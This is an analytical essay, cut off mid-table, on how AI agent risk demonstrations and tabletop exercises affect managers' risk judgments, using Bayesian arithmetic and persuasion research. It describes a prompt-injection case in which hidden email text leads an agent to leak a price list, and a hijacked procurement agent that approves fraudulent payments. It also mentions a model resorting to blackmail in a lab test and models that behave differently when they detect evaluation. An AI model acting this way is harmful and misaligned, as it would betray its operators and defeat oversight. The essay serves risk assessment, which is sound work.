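# How scenario demonstrations and tabletop exercises shape organizations' judgments of AI agent risk

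## Scenario demonstrations and tabletop exercises: what they are and what they help decide

Organizations use scenario demonstrations and tabletop exercises to examine what an AI agent might do wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code. A scenario demonstration is a staged or recorded case in which an agent behaves harmfully under conditions its organizers chose. In a tabletop exercise, staff hold a guided discussion of how they would respond to an imagined incident, without touching a live system. Both probably appeal to organizations partly because agents are new and few organizations have a record of their own accidents with them.

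A hypothetical wholesaler with a few hundred staff is deciding whether to let an AI agent read staff email and make payments, so that it can match suppliers' invoices to orders and pay the ones that fit. A security firm that sells monitoring software for agents sends the managers a four-minute recording of a similar agent. In the recording, the agent opens an email containing instructions in white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't see. It follows the instructions and sends a reply with a confidential price list attached. A week later, the managers spend an hour discussing an imagined incident in which their own agent has paid a fraudulent invoice. By the end, most of them feel that they know much more about the risk, but they haven't yet decided whether to use the agent.

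The wholesaler's question is hard because an agent with access to payments can send money after misreading an invoice, whereas a chatbot would only give somebody a wrong answer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, ties the level of risk to the agent's privileges, meaning the systems it can enter and what it can do there. The guidance includes a scenario close to the wholesaler's. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded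 action.

The story is useful as an explanation of a mechanism, but it is fictional, and the passage gives no figure for how often such a thing happens. The passage still ends by calling the story an "incident" that "demonstrates" the danger of excessive privileges. That is an easy slip to make, but a manager reading in a hurry could think the story really happened.

### What a recording leaves out

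The wholesaler's managers now know that an agent can leak a file in this way, but not how often it would. The recording would look the same whether the security firm got its leak on one attempt in three or one in three hundred. To find the rate, somebody has to run the test many times and count the leaks. The success rate is the share of test runs in which the behavior or attack under study occurred, under stated conditions such as the model, the tools and the wording of the email. The denominator is the total number of runs, tasks or opportunities.

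The managers most need a base rate, which is how often an event happens across all relevant cases. For the wholesaler, the cases might be companies that run a payment agent with similar controls for a year, and the event might be a leaked file or a stolen payment. Even a good success rate from the laboratory would not give them this number, because every laboratory run contains an attack. Attacks reach a real inbox at some other frequency, which the makers of the recording had no reason to measure.

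The recording is vivid, however. Vividness is the concrete, emotional or image-rich quality of information, separate from how much the information proves. The managers watched the price list being sent out. If the security firm had put the wholesaler's own logo on the document, the recording would have been more vivid but no better as evidence.

Benchmarks measure how often an outcome occurs across a fixed set of tasks. Testers run the tasks on an agent, often on several agents for comparison, and score each run by the same rule. The resulting rate applies only to the benchmark's own tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that security evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly capture real deployment conditions. A buyer can at least check whether anyone has tested a product. *The 2025 AI Agent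 Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and includes evaluation and safety among its six categories of information.

In a red-team test, testers deliberately search for failures, trying one approach after another until something breaks. This is a good way to find and fix weaknesses, and the same agencies recommend it for finding loopholes and unintended behavior. But it is a poor way to estimate how often failures happen unless the testers also log every attempt that caused no failure. The wholesaler's recording may well show the most striking failure from a long red-team test, but viewers could not tell that from the recording alone.

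Reports of real incidents describe harm that nobody staged. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines one class of these incidents. In a "control incident," an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or by an adversary. The leak in the recording would therefore not count even if it had happened at a real company, because the agent was following an attacker's email. It would be a more familiar kind of security breach. The distinction matters when a presenter puts such a leak next to the widely reported laboratory test in which a model resorted to blackmail, because the two call for different defenses.

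A control incident can happen during a test. The three agencies wrote their document for organizations that train and evaluate agents, and an agent that gets past the controls around a test environment has really breached them, even if its task was artificial. The difference between a demonstration and an incident therefore depends on whether the people in charge arranged for the harmful behavior to be possible and stayed in control of it, not simply on whether it happened in a laboratory.

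Incident reports can establish that a harm occurs outside staged conditions, which a demonstration cannot do. But they usually don't show how often the harm occurs, because nobody reports the tasks an agent completes correctly. Staging may also matter more for AI agents than for something like a crash test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release on a large expert review, some models can tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behavior. A model might behave better when it detects a test, or it might recognize an obviously artificial story and act out the part. The managers cannot tell from the recording which of these happened, if either did.

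### What happens in a tabletop exercise

Tabletop exercises are much older than AI agents and come largely from emergency planning. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US emergency agency's doctrine, classes them as discussion-based exercises, unlike operations-based ones such as drills, in which people respond in real time. Cybersecurity has a similar division. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) contrasts tabletop exercises with technical exercises in cyber ranges, which are simulated environments for practicing attack and defense. It describes tabletop exercises as much less demanding to run and also relevant to people in less technical roles, such as IT management.

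In its planner handbook, CISA (2023) describes a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario, which the facilitator advances with updates on the situation. Exercise planners call these updates injects. At the wholesaler, the facilitator might announce after twenty minutes that a supplier has phoned to ask where its money is, and a little later that the agent has paid two more invoices to the same unknown account.

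Australia's government offers a ready-made tabletop exercise for AI. The facilitator guide in the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) sets out a 60-minute session for three to five people, including the facilitator. The session begins with ten minutes for an introduction and scenario briefing, followed by ten minutes of initial discussion, thirty minutes for presenting and discussing the injects, and ten minutes for agreeing on actions. The facilitator doesn't need to be senior or have technical knowledge. Participants read the Centre's list of essential AI practices beforehand but don't see the scenario until the session, to imitate the surprise of a real event.

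The guide includes three fictional scenarios, written with some help from AI: a customer-service chatbot starts giving misleading information, a recruitment screening tool raises concerns about discrimination, and a grant application drafted with generative AI contains inaccurate citations. None of them involves an agent with access to payments, so the wholesaler would have to write its own scenario or use one that doesn't closely match its situation. The National AI Centre advises teams to pick a scenario that reflects how they are using AI, and recommends the activity both to organizations that already use AI and to those still planning to.

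Much of the guide's practical advice is about getting past vague answers. If somebody says "we would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. If people get distracted by how the AI works, the facilitator steers them back to governance, accountability and decisions. The tone is no-blame throughout. At the end, the group writes down up to three priority governance issues and one to three actions it could realistically take forward in the next few months.

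A session like this could plausibly help the wholesaler a lot. In an hour the managers might discover that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the agent off, or that the bank's fraud line closes at six. But neither the timetable nor the closing list includes a question about how likely the incident is, and the design would make an answer hard to trust. The facilitator uses the injects as written, to "steadily increase pressure and complexity", even if the finance manager points out that a payment limit would have stopped the second transfer. The incident therefore gets worse in every session, however well the company is run.

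That is not a flaw in an exercise meant to find gaps. Under FEMA's doctrine, planners use existing risk assessments to choose what to exercise, and the exercise then assumes the event occurs. FEMA lists the exercise's products as recommended revisions to plans, policies and procedures, and an after-action report. An organization may leave a tabletop exercise with a new estimate of how probable the incident is, but the exercise was not designed to provide one.

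AI companies and US government bodies also use these exercises. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed "preparedness exercises" to Curi (2026) in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Government examples include CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* and the sessions that In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) advertises.

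### Four things a scenario can change

When someone reports that a demonstration or exercise "worked", it helps to ask what it changed. It may have drawn the managers' attention to leaks through email, which had not been on their agenda. It may have changed their risk judgment, meaning their belief about how likely and how severe the harm is. It may also have changed their readiness to respond, which includes knowing whom to call and having the authority to stop a payment. Finally, it may have changed the wholesaler's decision about whether to deploy the agent as planned, restrict it (for instance, by letting it read email but leaving payments to a person), buy protection such as the security firm's software, or pause the project.

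FEMA's definition of a tabletop exercise separates some of these. It lists several things an exercise may do: build conceptual understanding, identify strengths and weaknesses, "and/or" change perceptions of plans, policies and procedures. A participant can learn that the company's incident plan is thin without learning anything about how often the company will need it.

In practice, the four can occur separately, in most combinations. The wholesaler's managers might be badly shaken by the recording and still deploy the agent unchanged because a competitor already has one. They might require human approval for every payment without changing their view of the risk, because approval turned out to take little effort. A team that has rehearsed the fraudulent invoice may respond faster when one arrives but still misjudge its likelihood by a factor of ten.

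Organizations can also make a decision without an estimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to extend their access and autonomy in phases. A company that followed this advice strictly would keep its agent away from payments for now, whatever the recording showed. The rule is arguably too cautious, but it is based on how bad an error could be and how little anyone can yet predict, and a dramatic video adds hardly any information about either.

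For the same reason, a study of one outcome is weak evidence about the others. When participants report feeling better prepared after an exercise, their reports measure their confidence and may reflect their readiness, but don't show whether their risk judgments are accurate. An experiment may find that a vivid story raises people's estimates of a danger without showing whether they would spend money to reduce it or give up a useful tool. A company that buys monitoring software the week after a demonstration may have been planning to buy it anyway. Much of the available research also concerns phishing, epidemics or business planning, where the hazards have longer records than those of AI agents, so its findings need to be re-examined before anyone applies them to the wholesaler.

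It is easy to measure how much a scenario changes people's judgments. Suppose the finance manager would have put the chance of a serious loss in the agent's first year at 2% before the recording, and puts it at 20% after the tabletop exercise. A questionnaire would show a large effect. If the true figure is about 15%, the two formats have brought the estimate much closer to it. If the true figure is about 1%, they have made a decent estimate far worse, and the wholesaler may pay for protection it does not need or turn down an agent that would have served it well. The before-and-after scores are the same in both cases, so the evidence also has to show whether scenarios make people's judgments more accurate.

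## What a demonstration can tell a careful decision maker

Whether the recording made the wholesaler's managers more accurate depends on what they should have concluded from it. We can use probability theory to work out what an ideal viewer would conclude, one who knows how the security firm produced the recording and makes no arithmetic mistakes. Finance managers aren't expected to reason this way, but they can't learn more from the recording than the ideal viewer could, which is fairly little.

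### One run, announced in advance

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In its odds form:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the risk is high ÷ chance of the evidence if the risk is low)

Suppose the finance manager thinks the agent leaks a file in either 10% or 1% of runs with a booby-trapped email, and considers the lower rate four times as likely. The odds on the higher rate are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The security firm announces that it will run the test exactly once, then does so in front of everyone, and the agent leaks the price list. A leak on a single run is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so the odds become 10 to 4 and the probability of the higher rate rises to 71%.

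One run can therefore be strong evidence. Its strength depends only on the ratio in brackets, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, and not on how vivid the run is.

### A recording picked from many runs

The managers didn't watch a run announced in advance, however. They received a recording, and the firm may have made hundreds of attempts before it had one worth sending. If the agent leaks in a share p of runs, a single run passes without a leak with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the firm ends up with at least one leak to show is therefore:

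1 − (1 − p)^n

This example uses n = 300 and adds the possibility that the agent almost never leaks, say in 0.01% of runs. The table is for a manager who starts out leaning towards that view.

| True leak rate | Belief before | Chance that one announced run leaks | Belief after that leak | Chance of at least one leak in 300 runs | Belief after a recording picked from 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
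| 0.01% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 13% | 95% | 57% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 87% | nearly 100% | 40% |

After a leak on one announced run, the manager should be fairly sure that the agent leaks often. After a recording picked from 300 runs, the manager can nearly rule out a leak rate of 0.01%, but the odds of 1% against 10% have barely changed, from 30 to 20 before the recording to 57 to 40 after it. The firm was very likely to get its recording at either rate, so the likelihood ratio between them is only about 1.05, compared with 10 for the single run.

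The demonstration is still weak evidence if the manager is uncertain about n. If the manager thinks the firm is equally likely to have made one attempt or 300, the demonstration favors a leak rate of 10% over 1% by a factor of only about 1.14. A count of leaks and runs would be far more informative. Three leaks in 300 runs, for example, would favor 1% over 10% by about two billion to one. The firm could report that count in one sentence if somebody kept a log.

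Without the count, the recording shows that something can happen but not how often. How much a viewer learns from it depends on what they believed beforehand. A manager who already assumed it could happen learns very little, but one who was sure that an agent would ignore hidden text learns something important, and might sensibly keep the agent away from payments until somebody measures the rate.

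The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of a leak and that no run affects another. Red-team testers usually break both assumptions, because they rewrite the email after each failure. Suppose they fail 299 times, then find a wording that works, and it works again in 60% of reruns. "One success in 300 attempts" and "60%" are both accurate, but the 60% is more useful for judging the risk from a criminal, who can search as patiently as the testers did or copy the wording from a blog. If the harm is instead something the agent might do with no attacker present, such as deleting records to finish a task, the 299 failures are a good reason to think the behavior is rare in ordinary use, because ordinary users aren't searching for a request that triggers it.

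### A test with no failures

Companies that sell agents, by contrast, would rather show an agent that behaves well. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier reports 100 runs with booby-trapped emails and no leaks. Surgeons face a similar problem when they judge the risk of an operation that has had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule that the statistician James Hanley had helped to popularize: after n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, if n is above 30.

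The rule of three follows from the expression above, because the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. For 100 clean runs, this puts the upper limit on p at about 3%. An agent that leaked in 3% of such runs would complete 100 runs without a leak about one time in twenty, so the supplier's result can't exclude that rate with much confidence. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the supplier would need about 30,000 clean runs.

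The gap matters because agents and chatbots do far more work after release than before it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. It gives the chance of at least one bad output as 1 minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms, where p_i is the chance that query i produces one. This is the selection formula again, with a different chance for each query. A large deployment therefore exposes rare failures in the same way that a patient tester does, through many attempts.

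Their method estimates the probability of the bad output for every test query, even when the model usually refuses, instead of only recording whether that output appeared. To forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, they fit a line to the ten highest scores (after a transformation) and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. More recently, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict reliably how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk.

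This is much better than finding no failures and stopping there, but it isn't enough for the wholesaler. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and a set of booby-trapped emails is very different from an ordinary week's email.

### From the test to the workplace

To get from a success rate to a number of incidents, the wholesaler needs three more quantities:

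expected events per year = tasks per year × chance that the tested conditions arise in a task × success rate under those conditions × chance that nothing stops the act

Suppose a laboratory has properly tested the wholesaler's agent and found that a certain kind of hidden instruction makes it send money to a stranger in 96% of runs. Suppose also that the agent handles 100,000 tasks a year, that one task in a million includes an email with such an instruction, and that a payment limit or an alert colleague stops half of the bad payments. These invented figures give 100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.048 successful bad payments a year, or about one every 21 years.

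An attack that succeeds less often in tests could easily be the greater danger. If it succeeded in 1% of runs but turned up in one task in a thousand, the same calculation would give 0.5 events a year, roughly ten times as many as for the stronger attack. A manager who ranked the two problems by their test results would fix the less dangerous one first.

Suppose the agent's supplier runs it for a hundred similar wholesalers, which together give it 10 million tasks a year. The supplier should then expect 4.8 events a year, or about one every eleven weeks, although the expected number for each wholesaler is still 0.048 a year. The supplier has good reason to treat the fault as urgent, even though a single customer may reasonably worry more about another risk, such as an unlocked loading bay.

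The largest uncertainty in the calculation is how often the conditions arise. If the true success rate were 48% instead of 96%, the answer would only halve. But the estimated chance that the conditions arise could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and the true chance can change quickly once criminals learn that a trick works. If the conditions arose in one task in 10,000, the single wholesaler would face 4.8 events a year. Watching more recordings won't narrow this range, so the wholesaler would do better to search its own inbox for hidden text.

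The last factor has to be the chance that nothing stops *this* act, given that the attack has already got past the agent. A colleague who catches half of ordinary errors may catch a far smaller share of payments based on convincing forged invoices.

Putting a cautious figure into every gap can make the combined estimate far more pessimistic than intended. Suppose the wholesaler finds no hidden instructions in 10,000 past tasks, and its payment check stops all 100 test payments. The rule of three gives 95% upper limits of 0.03% and 3%, which together with the 96% produce about 0.86 events a year. More central guesses of one in 10,000 and one in 100 produce about 0.1. The cautious answer is nine times higher, and it is more pessimistic than either 95% limit because it sets both rates at their upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding, and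 *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds may backfire in later decision calculations. The latter advises people to be "candid" rather than conservative, which means using everything they know and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation.

A rough figure is often enough to make a decision. If a fraudulent payment would cost the wholesaler $200,000, then 0.048 events a year would cost it about $9,600 a year on average. That is roughly the most it should pay each year for software that prevents all of them, though it might reasonably pay more if one such loss could close the business.

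### When the presenter has something to sell

The security firm earns money if the managers are worried. Economists have studied this situation for decades, usually assuming that the presenter can choose what to show but cannot lie, and that the audience knows the presenter's motives.

Even a selfish presenter can end up being fully honest. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters. Suppose the wholesaler's managers know the firm ran 300 tests. A firm that found 200 leaks would gladly publish the number. Silence would then suggest fewer than 200, so a firm that found 150 would want to publish too, and so on down, until silence means the firm found none.

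This no longer holds when the audience has time for only part of the data. Milgrom shows that the salesman may then present the most favorable items, while the buyer assumes that everything left out was no better than the weakest item shown. Managers with only four minutes should likewise assume that the recording is the most alarming evidence the firm has. They are worse off than Milgrom's buyer because they don't know how many tests there were. Milgrom mentions the case in which the buyer can't verify the amount of data, but leaves it to others.

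Selection also makes a demonstration less precise as evidence. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender who has many true anecdotes and can pass on one. Even when the sender's aims differ only slightly from the receiver's, the sender tends to pick an extreme case, although a typical one is almost certainly available. A receiver who knows the number of anecdotes can correct for the slant, but an estimate based on an extreme case is still less precise. Under some distributions, the receiver does better with a like-minded sender who has a single anecdote than with an expert who has thousands. For the same reason, the wholesaler might learn more from another wholesaler's one month with the agent than from the security firm's best clip. When the sender can commit to a selection rule in advance, the problem largely disappears, and the sender generally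 passes on the most representative case.

A presenter who publishes every result can still influence the audience's judgment, because the presenter may also have designed the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge initially sees a 30% chance of guilt and convicts if it reaches 50%. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result raises the judge's belief to exactly 50%, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

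The investigation does not deceive the judge. The judge's estimated probability of guilt rises to 50% in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the rest, so it still averages 30%. But the judge decides correctly 70% of the time, as often as by acquitting everyone without an investigation. A security firm could do something similar with a test so harsh that many safe agents fail it. Even if its log were complete and its count accurate, the managers would still need to ask how often an agent that is safe in normal use would fail the same test.

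Selection isn't always bad for the audience, which surprised me less than it may surprise a statistician trained to fear it.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares how well the highest results from a larger batch and the same number of random results inform an audience that knows the batch size. Suppose each run of an agent produces a financial loss equal to the agent's true level of danger plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of 300 results varies less than half as much as a single random result, so the audience can subtract the expected exaggeration and be better informed. If the noise is exponential, which has a thicker upper tail, the highest result varies more than a random one and the audience is worse off.

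The wholesaler's recording doesn't benefit in this way, because it shows only that a leak occurred, and nearly any agent worth worrying about would have produced one in 300 attempts. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) uses a simpler model with yes-or-no variables. It finds that an evaluator who needs strong evidence before accepting a claim loses when the researcher reports only the better of two results. An evaluator who is easy to convince can gain from some kinds of selection, because a poor result is strong evidence against the claim when the researcher was free to look for a good one. If the security firm had found no leak in 300 attempts, that result would favor a leak rate of 0.01% over 1% by about twenty to one, but a firm that sells monitoring software has little reason to report it.

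Selection therefore does not bias managers who know how many runs there were and how the firm chose what to show. They can use the ratio of 1.05, and their beliefs will be right on average, though rather vague. Managers are misled when they treat a chosen run as typical. In the table, a manager who did so would be 87% sure that the leak rate was 10%, when only 40% confidence was justified. A 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* adds that uncertainty about the number of runs tends to hurt the audience, although an audience that overlooks selection altogether can occasionally end up better off, mainly when it was already strongly inclined to reject the claim. These results describe people who reason perfectly about a presenter's motives, but in *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, a laboratory test of the theory, participants playing the evaluator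 departed significantly from its predictions.

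## Experiments on vivid messages, stories and statistics

The security firm could have sent the wholesaler's managers a sentence instead of a recording: "An agent like yours leaked a price list after it read hidden text in an email." Managers who trusted the firm would learn nearly the same thing from either. Most people would still expect the recording to influence the managers more, and psychologists have been testing that expectation since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign people to read or watch one of two versions of a message, then ask how much they agree with it. Nearly all of the messages concern health, consumer products or public policy, and only a few recent studies deal with AI.

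### The vividness effect

In 1980 the psychologists Nisbett and Ross argued that vivid, concrete information influences people's inferences and behavior more than "pallid and abstract propositions" do. Their idea of vividness also included closeness to the person in time, space or the senses. They expected people to pay more attention to vivid information, think about it more and remember it more easily when making a judgment. The extra influence of vivid information became known as the vividness effect.

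In the first major review of the laboratory evidence, published in 1982, Taylor and Thompson judged the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all". They attributed this partly to the experiments, in which researchers made messages vivid in many loosely defined ways and participants had nothing else to look at. A vivid message might still have more effect in an office, where it competes with other emails for attention.

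In 1988, Collins and colleagues suggested that the persuasive effect of vivid messages was largely an illusion. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. If the same is true of recordings of AI agents, a security firm could easily overestimate how much its recording changes an audience's attitudes, and so could a manager who worries about how colleagues will react to it.

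Later evidence gives more support to Nisbett and Ross. In *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, a meta-analysis, Blondé and Girandola (2016) averaged the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions to act by 0.39. A gap of 0.31 means that the average person who got the vivid message agreed with it more strongly than about 62% of the people who got the plain one. If vividness had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

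Even this modest figure may be too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the two gaps fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They also left out 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they couldn't get the text or the necessary data, and they dropped studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the underlying averages. Dropping such studies pushes the average up. Their plots of the results were lopsided, as one would expect if small studies with weak results were missing, although a formal test fell just short of significance (p = .07 for attitudes and .09 for intentions). They concluded that publication bias was unlikely, but it seems safer to treat the question as open.

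The results also varied widely between studies. Vividness changed attitudes more when people remembered more of the message, when it prompted positive thoughts, and when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, rather than a threat such as HIV. A leaked price list is a threat, so the average probably overstates how much the firm's recording changes attitudes. But only eight studies measured memory and six counted positive thoughts, and about four in five of all the studies used students.

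### Detail that fits the argument

Vivid detail can also weaken a message. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, let people come across messages on two social issues as if by accident, without telling them to pay attention. People remembered less of the vivid messages and found them less persuasive, even though Nisbett and Ross's theory implies that vividness should have helped especially in this setting.

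One of those messages argued that airlines should not publicize terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, pointed out that someone who pictures a foaming martyr on their own flight would probably want to be warned, so the image works against the argument. They proposed that vivid detail helps a message when it fits the point and otherwise distracts people.

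In one experiment, 45 students read a message about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version said that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", while another said that reactions slow "to a snail's pace". The students rated the two vivid versions about equally vivid. Those who read the "bloody" version later recalled about 6.5 of the message's arguments on average, while those who read the "snail's pace" version recalled 4.2, the same as those who read the plain version.

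A second experiment, with 288 students, used the airline message again but varied the quality of its arguments. One deliberately weak argument was that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. People who think carefully about a message should find strong arguments much more convincing than weak ones. On a nine-point scale, the gap between strong and weak arguments was 2.1 points for the plain message, 2.6 when the vivid detail fitted the argument, and 1.2 when it distracted from it. The effect came from students who said they did not particularly enjoy thinking hard, while the others told strong arguments from weak ones whatever the style.

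This is more encouraging for demonstrations than the usual warning that vivid material stops people from using their judgment. The white text on a white background is vivid, but it is also how the attack works. Managers who see it may be better able to ask whether their own email filter would remove such text. A hooded actor typing in a dark room would be vivid but unrelated to the point, like the snail.

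Blondé and Girandola found no sign across studies that detail that fits the message persuades more than detail that distracts from it. Their finding may be compatible with Smith and Shaffer's, because Blondé and Girandola measured average agreement, while Smith and Shaffer's clearest result concerns how well people tell good arguments from bad ones. Smith and Shaffer's experiments are limited evidence, though, because there were only two, both done with students by one team.

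### Stories against statistics

The managers might also have received the firm's log, which showed three leaks in 300 runs. Researchers have often compared these two kinds of message by having one group read about a single person's experience and another read figures from many people. Both messages usually recommend the same thing.

Reviews of research on narrative and statistical evidence disagree. Allen and Preiss published an early meta-analysis in 1997. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014) separated effects on beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Xu (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, combined 65 comparisons with 13,113 people. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, examined 61 papers to identify when anecdotes are more persuasive than facts. Choi,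 Chen and Guo (2025) reviewed messages about the environment in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, used 14 studies to test whether the advantage of a story lasts.

| Review | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Preiss | Stories and statistics | Statistics ahead, r = .101 (about 0.20 standard deviations) |
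| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* | Stories and statistics | Statistics ahead on beliefs and attitudes, stories ahead on intentions |
| Xu | Stories and statistics | No significant difference, r = .016 (about 0.03 standard deviations) |
| Freling and colleagues | Anecdotes and statistics | Anecdotes ahead when people are emotionally engaged, statistics ahead when they are not |
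| Choi and colleagues | Stories and statistics about the environment | Stories raise risk perception and intentions; the effect of statistics on attitudes depends on conditions |
| Oschatz and Marker | Stories and any message that isn't a story | Stories ahead by 0.14 standard deviations at once and 0.16 later |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the stories were compared with. Oschatz and Marker's comparison messages include brochures and teaching materials that only give reasons, and a story can be more persuasive than a dull leaflet without being more persuasive than a good statistic. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 earlier reviews and found the same pattern. The evidence comparing stories with statistics was mixed, but stories did better than other kinds of control message.

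The reviews also measured different outcomes. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had an immediate advantage of 0.17 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.16 on intentions, but no detectable advantage on beliefs (0.02). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* reports a similar pattern. At the wholesaler, the recording might bring the managers closer to buying monitoring software while hardly changing what they believe about leaks. That would be awkward, since the firm presents the recording as information about the risk.

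Choi and colleagues' finding that stories raise risk perception seems to contradict this. But questionnaires on risk perception often mix how likely a harm seems with how much it worries people, and a story could easily affect worry more than perceived likelihood. Choi and colleagues also found that video strengthens the effect of stories on risk perception, and that statistics affect attitudes more when presented in local terms. A count of suspicious emails in the wholesaler's own inbox would be a local statistic, and might compete with the recording better than a laboratory's figure would.

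Emotional engagement probably explains some of the rest. According to Freling and colleagues, anecdotes are more persuasive when the threat is severe, the issue concerns health or the issue affects the person deciding, while statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild or affects somebody else. The average difference across both kinds of situation could easily be near zero, as it was in Xu's analysis, even if neither kind of evidence is weak. In Xu's data, stories did have a significant advantage in health messages that encouraged prevention.

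*Involved but Inaccurate*, an earlier working paper by Freling, Saini and Yang, tested the idea directly by putting the two kinds of evidence in conflict. The researchers asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favored one policy, and a colleague's personal experience favored the other. People relied more on the ratings when the researchers raised their involvement without making them feel vulnerable, but more on the colleague's experience when the involvement came from a sense of vulnerability.

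A security firm's presentation might start by persuading the managers that companies like theirs are easy targets. If the insurance result carries over, that opening would make them give more weight to the recording that follows and less to any numbers that contradict it. The result may not carry over, because travel insurance is a private purchase and a company has procedures that a traveler lacks.

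Researchers often explain the power of stories by narrative transportation, becoming so absorbed in a story that one loses track of one's surroundings. People normally resist obvious persuasion by thinking of counterarguments, and absorbed readers do this less. In Oschatz and Marker's data, stories did absorb people more than other messages, but this accounted for an effect of only about 0.01 on what they thought afterwards, compared with 0.13 from other causes. Transportation did not explain the later effects at all. Only seven of their studies had measured absorption of any kind, so the estimate is rough.

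The advantage of stories over other messages lasted. The gap was about the same at follow-ups held one to 180 days after people saw the message, or about two months later on average. Both kinds of message may have faded at the same speed, so the wholesaler's managers may not still feel in spring what they felt after a presentation in January. Nearly all of these studies concerned health.

### The As-If Machine

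The messages in these reviews were mostly the same for every reader. A language model can now write each reader a story set in that reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and tested it in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analyses.

A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. One AI component then writes the opening of an event in that person's life, another predicts how the event would affect them, and a third combines the two into a plot. The participant sees the opening and continues the story. Whenever they pause, a fourth component suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

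Each experiment had three randomly assigned groups. One group wrote with the machine about the issue under study for six or seven minutes. The second read a story by experts on the same issue. The third also wrote with the machine, but about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colors, so the researchers could separate the effect of the topic from that of an enjoyable writing task.

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about US science funding. Participants in the main group wrote about needing a specialist and having to wait 14 months because the government had cut grants for training such doctors. The experts' story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. Its experts' story came from a NATO workshop on such an attack.

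The researchers then measured psychological closeness, meaning how concrete and personally relevant the issue felt to participants. They also measured support for policies such as more spending. The table gives the machine's advantage in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Science funding, against the experts' story | Science funding, against unrelated writing | Satellites, against the experts' story | Satellites, against unrelated writing |
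|---|---|---|---|---|
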